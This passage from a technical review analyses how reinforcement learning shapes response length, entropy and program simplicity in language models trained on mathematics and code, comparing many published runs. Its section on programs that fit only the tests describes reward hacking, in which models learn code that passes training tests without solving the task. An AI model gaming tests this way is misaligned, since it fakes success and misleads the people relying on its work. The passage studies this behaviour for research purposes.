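Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the collapse, those that combine high probability with a high advantage. Their method Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of the update, about 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities. Average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

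| Model | GRPO | GRPO with upper limit 1.28 | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Responses grew steadily under their methods and became longer than under plain GRPO. Once entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. Of these comparisons, this one gives the best evidence that preserving entropy can lengthen responses. But accuracy also rose, so the extra length may have come from learning to use longer, more successful solutions rather than directly from entropy.

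Results with Clip-Cov also vary between projects. *What Broke & Why* used it to train an agent after earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. It reports that entropy declined slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, and that accuracy improved on questions that needed only one step of research. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 late in training, between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses grew to the token limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around that time, most updates had no difference in rewards to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to select, so training did little to help the model recover.

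### Length can change while entropy stays steady

The Skywork project's main run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model suggests that the token limit can matter more than entropy. Adaptive control generally kept entropy at or above 0.2 in every stage. The first stage had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off around 40% of responses. Over that stage, average length on AIME 2024, measured with a much higher limit, fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Later stages raised the training limit, and responses grew again and accuracy improved. The entropy target was the same throughout, so it can't explain why responses first shrank and then grew.

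*JustRL*, a second example, controlled entropy only through an upper clipping limit of 1.28, the same value that failed in the Skywork comparison. Average entropy per token stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 while responses shrank to around half their starting length, so the entropy of the whole response must have fallen by nearly half. Because individual token choices stayed about as varied as before, entropy collapse can't explain the shortening, though truncation still can.

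He and colleagues also added a penalty for responses that came within about 4,000 tokens of the limit. Entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty. They think the penalty made the model settle on shorter responses before it had explored enough, but they don't report response length for this run. When they also switched to a more lenient answer checker, accuracy levelled off at 45% while entropy stayed in the same low range, so lower entropy alone can't explain the further drop.

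## Response length when models are trained to write code

Most of the training runs described so far used mathematics problems, but Wu and colleagues observed their "simplicity bias" in a run on programming problems. The difference matters for length because the answer to a programming problem is itself a fairly long piece of text, and a model can often write it without reasoning first.

### The LeetCode experiment

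Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LeetCode-2K, a set of about 2,000 programming-interview problems. Over about 500 training steps, accuracy rose and the average response became shorter. The length axis of their plot runs from about 250 to 350, so the drop was probably no more than about 100 tokens. They sampled 16 responses per problem and trained for at most ten passes through the data, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a KL weight of 0.001, an entropy weight of 0.005 and an effective batch size of 256.

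The plot doesn't give a unit, but the values are too high to be reasoning steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues count steps and call token counts "neither rigorous nor meaningful" as a measure of reasoning. They point out that a model can take more steps while using fewer tokens for each. By their own argument, the falling curve doesn't show that the model was taking fewer steps.

Part of the drop could also reflect fewer wrong responses. If correct responses averaged 250 tokens and wrong ones 370, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 60% would lower the overall average from 346 tokens to 298. That 48-token decrease is about half of the largest drop consistent with the plot.

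Memorization is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues used LeetCode-2K for both training and evaluation and don't mention holding out any problems. If the batch size of 256 refers to responses, each step covered 16 problems, and 500 steps made about four passes through the dataset. A model that has already earned a reward for solving a problem may write the same solution again with less preparation. Testing the model on new problems would show how much memorization contributed.

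The main text refers readers to an appendix for ablations (runs that change one setting at a time), but in the May 2025 version that appendix contains only a table of settings. The evidence therefore comes from one model trained on one dataset with one group of settings. It shows that GRPO can shorten responses while accuracy rises, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen reasoning. But it doesn't show which part of the training shortened the responses, or whether other models would behave the same way.

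### Five coding runs compared

Other projects have trained models on code with quite different settings. *CODEREASONER* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict what a program does rather than write one. *SRPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on code, mathematics and a mixture of the two. *TAROT* (Park, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models on Python problems, with tests at four levels of difficulty. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to update code for new versions of software libraries.

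| Run | Starting model | Starting length (tokens) | Token limit | Loss averaged over | KL and entropy weights | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | within about 250–350 | – | – | KL 0.001, entropy 0.005 | fell |
| Tang, Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, after tuning on long reasoning | –; about 35% of responses over the limit | 4,096 | each response | KL penalty of unstated weight | fell |
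| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, code only | Qwen2.5-32B base model | – | 10,000 | all tokens | no KL penalty | hard to increase |
| Park and colleagues | nine Qwen and Gemma chat models | – | 4,096 | – | KL 0.01 | fell in abler models |
| Wu, Yao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | about 300 | – | all tokens | – | rose to about 400 |

Dashes mark missing values, and the settings for Zhang, Wang and colleagues are those of their main run. No two rows differ in just one setting, so the table can't show which setting caused a difference in length. Training on code didn't affect length the same way in every run. The first and last runs started from related models of the same size, with responses of similar length, but responses got longer in one and shorter in the other.

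### Verbose starting models and truncation

Tang, Ye and colleagues report the clearest case of shortening. Much of it occurred because, before reinforcement learning, their models often didn't end their responses. The task was to predict a program's output from its input, or to find an input that would produce a given output. The models had first been fine-tuned on chains of thought from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and learned to check and correct their work as it does. In one example, a model went back and forth on whether an input should be a string or a list, and repeated itself indefinitely.

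GRPO training then gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and 0 for an answer that was wrong or exceeded 4,096 tokens. Tang, Ye and colleagues intended this to discourage long responses. During training, the share of responses over the limit fell from about 35% to 5%, and average length also fell.

A drop in truncation that large can shorten the average considerably by itself. Suppose every response that finishes has 1,000 tokens, before and after training. Counting each truncated response as 4,096 tokens, the average falls from

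$$0.35\times4{,}096+0.65\times1{,}000\approx2{,}084$$

to

$$0.05\times4{,}096+0.95\times1{,}000\approx1{,}155$$

That is a 45% reduction, although no finished response has become more concise. If finished responses have 2,000 tokens instead, the reduction is 23%.

Most of the improvement in accuracy must have come from better answers rather than from more responses finishing. The mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, so the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 90%. At the start, 65% of responses finished, and about 46% of those were correct. If training had only taught the model to finish more often, with the same accuracy among finished responses, the share of correct answers would have reached only about 44%.

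The reasoning was still useful. When Tang, Ye and colleagues trained a version that had to answer without reasoning, it averaged 48.9% over eight tasks, compared with 77.1% for the full method and 59.0% for the untrained model. The reward would therefore discourage a collapse to bare answers here. They also trained a model with GRPO but without the earlier tuning on long reasoning. Its length curve would help show whether responses also shrink when the starting model isn't verbose, but they report only its accuracy.

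Verbosity is a less obvious explanation for the LeetCode run, where responses averaged only around 300 tokens, but a few very long responses can raise such a low average considerably. If 2% of responses run to 4,096 tokens and the rest average 270, the overall average is about 347. Eliminating only the very long responses would lower it to 270. Wu and colleagues don't list a token limit or a truncation rate among their settings, so this explanation remains possible.

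Plotting the median would help rule this out. Median length fell in Plesner and colleagues' training runs on short Python problems. A 2% share of very long responses would hardly affect a median, so either the typical response became shorter or the looping they noticed early in training was much more common than 2%.

### Why code-only training may keep responses short

Tang, Ye and colleagues also suggest that responses shorten because of the nature of coding tasks. They cite Zhang, Wang and colleagues for the finding that GRPO on code alone makes responses shorter over time. But that paper, *SRPO*, says that significant increases in length were difficult to achieve with code-only training, and that the resulting responses were much shorter than those of a model trained only on mathematics. Neither result shows that responses became shorter during training on code.

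In the study's examples, the model trained only on code often left its reasoning section empty and went straight to the program. After training only on mathematics, it reasoned step by step even when the task was to write code. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of problem from the start, responses grew only slightly longer, and the model again tended to answer coding problems with code and almost no planning.

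They saw this as a conflict between the long reasoning that helps with mathematics and the brief style typical of code, so they trained on mathematics first and added code later. Compared with mixing the two throughout, this raised accuracy from 40.5% to 44.3% on AIME 2024 and from 35.1% to 38.7% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent competitive programming problems. Response length didn't increase significantly after they added code, which they had expected because they believe coding tasks don't usually need longer reasoning.

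The improvement on LiveCodeBench makes that belief less certain. If the longer reasoning learned from mathematics caused it, then a model trained on code from the start missed a more accurate way of working. Training may not have found it because the starting model seldom reasoned before writing code. If a model reasons first in 1% of its attempts, a group of 32 responses, the size Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, has only about a 28% chance of including at least one such attempt. Most updates would then reinforce programs written without reasoning.

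In that case, the bias would favour solutions that were already likely under the starting model, and responses would stay short because those solutions happened to be short. Giving the model a few worked examples of reasoning before coding could test this. If it began to write longer responses and solved more problems, its earlier responses were short because of a failure of exploration. If it went back to writing programs directly with no loss of accuracy, the reasoning had added length without enough benefit to justify it.

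Truncation probably did not keep these responses short. In their main run, Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the advantage of any response over 10,000 tokens to zero, so the update neither reinforced nor suppressed it. If they used the same rule in the code-only run, it did not directly penalize responses for reaching the limit.

### A coding run in which responses grew

Wu, Yao and colleagues trained a model to update code for software libraries that had changed since its training data was collected. Each of about 2,000 examples gave the model old code and a description of the change, and the model had to write the updated version. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was trained with DAPO, its responses grew from about 300 to about 400 tokens. On a separate benchmark of library updates, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 67.3% to 78.7%.

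The reward measured how closely the code matched a reference solution, without running the code, and included a penalty for invalid syntax. It also added 1 point if the response had a reasoning section followed by an answer section and subtracted 1 point otherwise. A program much longer or shorter than the reference would score worse, so the extra 100 tokens probably went into the reasoning.

The format reward may have contributed to the growth. The total reward fell early in training and recovered later, mainly because the model at first followed the required format less often. If the model left the reasoning section out of some responses during this period and later included it again, average length would have risen. Following the format earned 2 points more than breaking it, which gave the model a strong incentive to return to the format, although even a brief reasoning section would have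 been enough.

Wu, Yao and colleagues don't think length and reasoning ability were directly related here. They suggest that responses stayed fairly short because updating code requires little thought. That could explain why the responses stopped growing at about 400 tokens, but not why they grew at all. The growth shows that a coding model's responses don't have to get shorter when they start at about 300 tokens.

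### The loss formula and the regularising terms

The algorithms could also have contributed to the difference between these two runs, because DAPO doesn't share standard GRPO's bias towards short correct responses. Wu and colleagues say they used GRPO but don't list the averaging rule among their settings.

If the training used the standard rule of dividing by response length, it could have shortened responses even when length had no relation to success. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a problem. The two correct ones have 150 and 450 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 300 each. Correct and wrong responses both average 300 tokens, but dividing by length still lowers the model's average response length. Programs that a model writes with and without reasoning could easily differ in length by this much. If the wrong responses varied more in length than the correct ones,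 the division would raise the average.

Wu, Yao and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, which raised its score on the benchmark to 74.6%. The growth in length they describe comes from the DAPO run. If responses also grew under GRPO, the reward or the task would explain the growth better than the averaging rule does.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are unlikely to have shortened responses in the LeetCode run. The starting model's responses were longer, so the penalty would have opposed the change, and at a weight of 0.001 it was probably too weak to matter much. In theory, an entropy bonus tends to delay the end of a response. If either term affected length, it probably limited the shortening, so repeating the run with both weights at zero should produce responses at least as short.

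*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with a KL penalty. Its responses became shorter and then longer, but never exceeded their original length. As the responses lengthened, the KL divergence from the starting model fell. The paper suggests that the penalty was pulling the model back towards its old, longer responses, and that the growth didn't come from new reasoning skills. This fits the data, but the paper doesn't include a run without the penalty to confirm it.

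The same paper checked whether the kind of response changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers some mathematics problems in prose and others with Python code, and its prose answers are longer, so a shift towards code would reduce average length even if neither kind of answer became shorter. In this run, both kinds became shorter at first. A similar check on LeetCode problems would separate responses that reason before the program from those that don't.

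### Abler models and shorter completions

Park and colleagues provide the best support for a general link between ability and brevity in code. They trained each of their nine models for one pass through about 15,000 Python problems. They generated basic, intermediate, complex and edge-case tests for every problem, and varied which tests counted most towards the reward and when. More capable models tended to write shorter completions as training went on. Across the runs, average completion length correlated negatively with benchmark scores, and more strongly than final training reward did.

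Park and colleagues conclude that conciseness can be a practical sign of good reasoning. They suggest that short solutions capture the essential steps, while long ones often reflect uncertainty or an inefficient search. The pattern also agrees with Wu and colleagues' theory, in which more capable models need fewer steps, although completion length is measured in tokens, not steps.

The correlation is weak evidence that shorter responses improve a given model, because most of the variation in scores comes from differences between models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 58.5%. The best training schedule raised these scores by only 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively. If larger models write less, shorter completions will therefore correlate with higher scores even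 if, for each model, the runs with shorter completions score no higher than the others.

Reward correlates only weakly with benchmark scores because some schedules rewarded only the basic tests and others only the complex ones, so the same reward could reflect very different levels of skill. Average completion length is measured the same way however the tests are weighted, which makes it easier to compare across schedules. Comparing different schedules for the same model would be more informative than pooling all the runs.

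The larger models also received twice as many updates per pass through the data, because Park and colleagues halved the batch size from 8 to 4 for the two 7-billion-parameter models and the 9-billion-parameter model to save memory. If each update shortens completions a little, the extra updates alone would make the larger models' completions shrink more.

Park and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct model with limits of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. As the limit rose, scores generally fell on HumanEval but often improved on MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks. They suggest that a larger limit encourages verbose, error-prone solutions to the HumanEval problems.

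That explanation is problematic because the limit only sets when generation must stop. Raising it can't affect responses that finish within 4,096 tokens, and longer responses would usually fail under the lower limit anyway. A higher limit should therefore leave the score unchanged or raise it, as it did on MBPP. The decline on HumanEval could come from random variation between samples or from how the evaluation software extracts code, for instance if a model writes a correct program and then, given more room, replaces it with a wrong one.

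Park and colleagues also compared KL weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A weight of 0.01 scored best on HumanEval, while 0.05 scored best on MBPP and on problems from the competition site Codeforces. They report scores but not completion lengths for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a higher weight would have kept completions closer to their original length.

### Reasoning models that train on code after mathematics

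Models that already write long chains of thought can use tens of thousands of tokens to answer a coding problem. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on mathematics with token limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000, then on code with limits of 24,000 and 32,000, and finally on mathematics again.

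Under the 8,000-token limit, which initially cut off about 30% of responses, the model learned to compress its reasoning. In the next two stages, responses grew longer and accuracy improved. The problems also became harder from stage to stage, which alone would have raised the average length. But harder problems should make length jump at the start of a stage, and Liu, Yang and colleagues describe a gradual increase in the 16,000-token stage, so the model's behaviour probably changed as well.

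In code training, too, filtering the problems can raise the average response length without any change in the model. In the 32,000-token code stage, after the first pass through the data, Liu, Yang and colleagues removed problems that the model solved in every attempt. If half of the problems are easy and take 4,000 tokens each, and the other half are hard and take 16,000, removing the easy ones raises the average from 10,000 tokens to 16,000, even though the model would answer every problem as before. The average length can therefore grow during training even when it would stay the same on a fixed set of test problems.

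Training on mathematics also made this model better at code. The four mathematics stages alone raised its accuracy on the August 2024 to February 2025 version of LiveCodeBench from 48.8% to 53.5%. The full sequence, with both code stages, raised it to 57.2%. More than half of the total gain could therefore come from training in which responses had mostly grown. This makes it unlikely that coding accuracy generally depends on shorter reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the extra length helped.

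The last mathematics stage also gives some evidence about what a model learns from a token limit. Liu, Yang and colleagues ran it once with truncated responses left out of the update and once with a penalty for them. On a more recent version of LiveCodeBench, the model scored 45.1% without the penalty and 48.0% with it. When they doubled the limit for testing to about 64,000 tokens, the scores were 45.7% and 48.7%. The gap stayed at about three points, but it should have narrowed if the model had only learned to finish within the limit. The penalty therefore seems to have improved the reasoning in some other way too.

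*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also trains its model, Loopie Thinking, on mathematics before code, and keeps the two separate because response lengths learned on one might interfere with the other. Training begins with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and most responses finish within it. The limit doubles once more than 10% of responses exceed it, which leaves room for responses to grow during training and reduces the pressure to shorten them. Tang, Ye and colleagues, by contrast, kept their limit fixed at 4,096 tokens although about a third of responses exceeded it, and their model adapted by writing shorter responses.

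The Loopie project's code problems include LeetCodeDataset, which Wu and colleagues cite as the source of LeetCode-2K. Their chat model averaged about 300 tokens per response on problems from this collection, while Loopie Thinking, which trains on a pool that includes it, is allowed responses at least 100 times as long. A drop of 100 tokens in the chat model's responses is therefore poor evidence about the best length for solving these problems, because a model with different habits may approach them in a completely different way.

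## Whether the programs themselves become simpler

A response to a coding problem usually contains reasoning followed by a program, so a change in its total length can come from either part. Suppose a response has 150 tokens of reasoning and 180 tokens of code. If training cuts the reasoning to 60 tokens, the response becomes 27% shorter while the program stays the same. If the reasoning instead grows to 400 tokens and the code shrinks to 120, the response gets longer even though the program gets shorter. The falling length curve in Wu and colleagues' LeetCode run therefore doesn't show whether the model's programs changed.

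Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, tracked the lengths of the reasoning and the program separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to turn a written planning problem into a mathematical model and then into a program for a solver, which is software that finds the best values for the variables. The reasoning and the program had to go between separate tags. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the format earned up to 1 more. As accuracy rose, the reasoning grew longer, while program length fluctuated around the same level.

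The model learned the format early, so the format reward doesn't explain the later growth. The reasoning also seems to have helped. On IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, the trained model scored 31%, compared with 18% for a variant that wrote the program directly. On an easier benchmark, MAMO EasyLP, the direct variant scored slightly higher, 90.0% against 88.2%.

The programs improved even though their length hardly changed. In one of the paper's examples, a golf course must transport at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests, a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. If the program allows fractions of a cart, the minimum is 28.57. Declaring the variables to be whole numbers takes only a few tokens and changes the answer to 29. Human annotators checked 516 problems and found that errors in the variables, such as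 a missing whole-number declaration, fell from 6.6% of problems to 0.8%.

Solver programs follow a fixed pattern of variables, constraints and a call to the solver, so the problem largely determines their length. Most programming problems allow more choice in how to write the program. The result is good evidence that reasoning length and program length can change separately, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally doesn't change program length.

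The balance between reasoning and code also depends on the task. In the training data for *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026), a model for industrial code, chip-design answers had about 1,500 characters of reasoning and 6,900 of code, while the median reasoning for optimising GPU code was 19,015 characters long. Kadam, who reviewed 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

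### How to measure a program's simplicity

Program length can be counted in lines or tokens, but two programs of the same length can differ in other ways. This Python function checks whether a number is prime:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

It has seven lines. Its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, is 4. For an ordinary function, this is the number of branching points plus one, and the branching points here are two `if` statements and a loop. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), which gives coding agents feedback on the complexity of their code, asks them to simplify any function that scores above 6.

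Running time is separate from length and complexity. If the loop stops at the square root of $n$, the function still has seven lines and a complexity of 4, but it needs 999 divisions instead of 1,000,001 to confirm that 1,000,003 is prime. Tests with small numbers would hardly show the difference. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) had this problem with its training data. Few of the original tests ran for several seconds, so the project added tests to widen the range of running times.

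Variety is a property of a set of programs. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, measured it with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely disregards variable names and formatting. If $s(y_i,y_j)$ is the similarity of two programs on a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of $n$ samples is

$$1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(y_i,y_j)$$

A value near zero means the samples are nearly copies of one another. For one problem about sums of subsets, JPlag's scores separated programs that kept a set of reachable sums from those that filled in a table and those that searched recursively. But JPlag compares structure, so it can also give a low similarity score to two versions of the same algorithm.

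Short programs can still be complex by the other measures. According to *SWE-CI* (2026), models changed fewer lines than human programmers when solving the same maintenance tasks, but the models' code scored lower on a maintainability index that includes cyclomatic complexity. *code_transformed* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested wrote C and C++ code with lower cyclomatic complexity than human code. Both compared models with people, so neither shows what reinforcement learning changed.

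### What reinforcement learning changes

Training may favour programs with fewer branches. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model has to get every conditional statement right, so the probability of a correct program is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each one right. If a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds 51% of the time with three conditionals and 11% with ten. When a problem has both a plain solution and a heavily branched one, the plain one will tend to earn more reward.

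A reward for correctness does little to discourage code that never runs. In an example from Dou and colleagues, only 75% of a program ran on one test input. Standard training reinforces every token of a successful response, so an unnecessary branch gets as much reinforcement as the code that earned the reward. *StepCoder* avoids this by updating the model only on the tokens that ran.

The best evidence comparing models before and after training concerns the diversity of their programs. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of Python problems. When they rewarded only correctness, diversity fell in 57.2% of 2,745 comparisons with the starting models and rose in 36.1%. This is consistent with training favoring solutions that were already likely under the model, but the average drop was only 0.046. In a smaller experiment, an entropy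 term barely changed diversity (0.302 with it, 0.301 without).

*Re:Form* (2025) reports a clearer effect from regularisation. Its models were trained to write specifications in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. Without a KL penalty or an entropy term, reinforcement learning produced less varied specifications than the supervised starting model. The comparison removed both terms together, so the KL penalty, rather than the entropy term, may have caused the difference.

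Le Bronnec and colleagues also rewarded variety directly. Compared with training for correctness alone, this raised Qwen3-8B's diversity on MBPP from 0.305 to 0.927 and its accuracy from 79.1% to 90.0%. The effective number of groups of similar programs among the correct samples rose from 17 to 81. Few of MBPP's basic problems can have 81 distinct algorithms, so many of these groups probably share an algorithm and differ only in how the code is arranged. The extracted code stayed broadly similar in length across the training methods, so variety can change a lot without a matching change in program length.

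For complexity, the closest evidence comes from Kadam, who trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that targeted correctness, maintainability and security. Before and after training, the same ranking program picked the best of four samples:

| Measure | Model | Before | After | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Larger | 19.2 | 12.9 | ±2.2 |
| | Smaller | 20.7 | 14.0 | ±2.1 |
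| Cognitive complexity | Larger | 8.86 | 8.39 | ±0.92 |
| | Smaller | 9.91 | 9.37 | ±0.68 |

Cognitive complexity is similar to cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches. It fell slightly in both models, but by less than the margin of error. The change in an efficiency score based on the number of processor instructions was also within its margin of error. So even a reward that included maintainability had no clear effect on the programs' complexity.

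Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of code quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Wu and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Le Bronnec and colleagues all trained models without rewarding simplicity, but none of them report the number of paths through the programs or how long the programs take to run. We therefore don't yet know whether training for correctness alone makes programs less branched or faster.

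A fair test would compare correct programs for the same problems before and after training. Otherwise, programs for harder problems that the model learned to solve during training could raise the average complexity, much as harder problems can raise average response length.

### Two ways to get shorter programs

In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) gave an early example of a direct reward for brevity. They trained small neural networks from scratch to write programs in a language with eight single-character commands. The method kept a list of the ten best programs found so far and trained the network to reproduce them. In the main experiments, every program had 100 characters, most of which did nothing.

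In a separate experiment that combined this method with policy gradients, they let the length vary and added a bonus to the reward:

$$1-\frac{|P|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. The network found short programs for many tasks, including an 11-character program that reverses a list.

The bonus was large compared with the reward for passing tests, which they scaled to roughly between −1 and 1. Suppose a perfect program earns 1 from the tests and the maximum length is 100. The 11-character program then earns 1.89. A perfect program of 100 characters earns only 1, the same as an empty program, which gets the full bonus but no reward from the tests. A bonus this large works only when correct programs can be very short.

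Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, obtained shorter programs without a reward for brevity. Their models look at a picture and write a program that redraws it. In the SVG format, the program is a list of commands for drawing lines and curves. Standard training scores only the finished picture. Kaduri and colleagues also rendered the picture after each command and measured $\Delta_j$, the change in its similarity to the original. The additional advantage of token $t$ is

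$$A_t=\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge t}\lambda^{b_j-t}\Delta_j$$

where $b_j$ is the position at which command $j$ ends. As in PPO, $\lambda$ makes the credit fade with distance. At their setting of 0.9, a token gets 35% of the credit for an improvement ten tokens later. A command that leaves the picture unchanged earns nothing itself and delays the credit for the next useful one. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on a set of illustrations and a set of icons:

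| Training | Tokens, illustrations | Tokens, icons | Similarity score, illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 11,300 | 8,400 | 85.5 |
| Reward for the finished picture | 5,700 | 3,600 | 92.9 |
| Reward for progress | 3,500 | 2,800 | 95.9 |
| Both rewards | 2,500 | 2,100 | 97.5 |

Rewarding only the finished picture halved the length. The starting model often repeated commands that didn't improve the picture, and its average length on illustrations was not far below the limit of about 15,000 tokens. Much of this reduction may therefore come from less repetition, as in training runs that start from verbose coding models. The further reduction from the progress reward is more informative, because the runs with and without that reward started from the same model.

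Kaduri and colleagues also tried adding a length penalty to the reward for the finished picture when a program was more than half as long as a reference program. A moderate penalty shortened the programs and improved several measures of picture quality, while stronger penalties shortened them further but made the pictures much worse. Training with both rewards gave better pictures on all six measures than any penalty they tested, including one that produced even shorter programs. This is probably because the progress reward gives information about which commands are unnecessary, which a length penalty does not.

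These SVG programs have no branches, so each has a single execution path, whatever its length. They became simpler in that they had fewer commands, but we can't infer from this whether a similar reward would simplify the logic of an ordinary program.

### Programs that fit only the tests

A reward based on tests can also favour a program that doesn't solve the problem. If the tests for the prime-number function use only 2, 3, 5 and 7, a function that always returns `True` passes all of them. If the tests use every number from 1 to 10, this function fails, but others can still pass without checking for primes:

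| Function | Lines | Paths | Tests passed, 1 to 10 | Correct for other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division, as above | 7 | 4 | 10 | yes |
| `return True` | 2 | 1 | 4 | no |
| `return False` | 2 | 1 | 6 | no |
| A separate `if` for each of the ten numbers | 22 | 11 | 10 | no |
| `return n in {2, 3, 5, 7}` | 2 | 1 | 10 | no |

A program that only fits the tests can be much shorter or much longer than a correct one, so a change in program length doesn't show whether test-fitting is happening. The last function is shorter than the correct one, has fewer paths and runs faster on large numbers. Measures of simplicity are therefore useful only for programs that also pass tests not used in training. Rewarding the share of tests passed adds another problem, because `return False` would score 0.6.

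Test-fitting programs can also be easier to find. Suppose a model solves a hard problem properly once in 1,000 attempts but writes a constant that happens to pass the tests once in 20. A group of eight samples contains the constant about 34% of the time and a proper solution about 0.8% of the time. Training would mostly reinforce the constant because the starting model writes it more often, whether or not it is shorter.

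Abolafia and colleagues ran the programs on held-out tests to measure how often they fit the training tests without solving the task. On a task that required removing a character from a list, 18 of 25 runs of their method found a program that passed the training tests, but none passed the held-out ones. Across all tasks, an average of 13.0 of 25 runs passed the training tests and 5.7 passed the held-out tests. These programs all had 100 characters and earned no length bonus, so a reward for brevity can't have caused the test-fitting. The bonus didn't prevent it either, as one of the shortened programs worked only for lists of up to six items because the tests contained no longer ones.

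Kadam's review also describes cases in which reinforcement learning on a single automated measure of code quality led models to write trivial code.

But weak tests do not always lead to worse programs. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did best on LiveCodeBench when its reward came only from the basic tests. Training on basic tests also substantially improved the performance of the smallest Gemma model, while most other schedules lowered it. One possible reason is that their models went through the training problems only once, so they had little chance to learn the tests for any one problem. Abolafia and colleagues, by contrast, trained a separate network for each task and ran up to 20 million programs against the same tests.

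A loose check of the answer can have the same effect as missing tests. When evaluating their models, Guan and colleagues accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one. In the golf-cart problem, a program that omits the whole-number declaration is slightly shorter, and its answer of 28.57 would count as correct. But during training they used a tolerance of 0.01%, so the same program would earn no reward for its answer.

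## What explicit length penalties add, and what short reasoning costs

Most of the training runs described so far had no length term in the reward, so any shortening had to come from something else. Developers who want concise responses can reward short correct answers more than long ones. Shortening then increases the reward, so it isn't a bias in the strict sense.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model both ways. Their method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), scales the reward down as a response gets longer. The first two benchmarks below are mathematics and the last two are code:

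| Benchmark | Starting model | After plain GRPO | After GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13,213 tokens, 52.4% | 11,079 tokens, 57.1% | 7,923 tokens, 60.1% |
| MATH500 | 3,994 tokens, 92.1% | 5,006 tokens, 92.1% | 1,764 tokens, 94.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 11,496 tokens, 37.7% | 10,956 tokens, 42.4% | 7,504 tokens, 41.6% |
| MultiPL-E | 4,121 tokens, 69.7% | 4,794 tokens, 71.1% | 2,127 tokens, 70.9% |

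Plain GRPO shortened responses by 16% on AIME 2024 and 5% on LiveCodeBench, but lengthened them on the other two benchmarks. GR³ shortened them by 35% to 56% on all four, so most of the shortening here required the explicit length penalty. The model trained with GR³ was also more accurate on mathematics, so plain GRPO had evidently not reached the length at which Wu and colleagues' theory predicts accuracy would peak.

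*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning without a length penalty shortened responses on MATH500, and that adding a penalty shortened them further with little change in accuracy. Training had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may explain the shortening without a penalty.

### Two penalties with numbers

RLOO-LP, a method by Arora and Zanette, compares the length of a correct response with the lengths of other correct responses to the same problem:

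$$r=c\left[1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y|-\mu}{s}\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct lengths, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Adaptive Length Penalty, or ALP, charges for every token, and charges more on problems that the model usually solves:

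$$r=c-\beta\,|y|\,\max\!\left(a,\frac1G\right)$$

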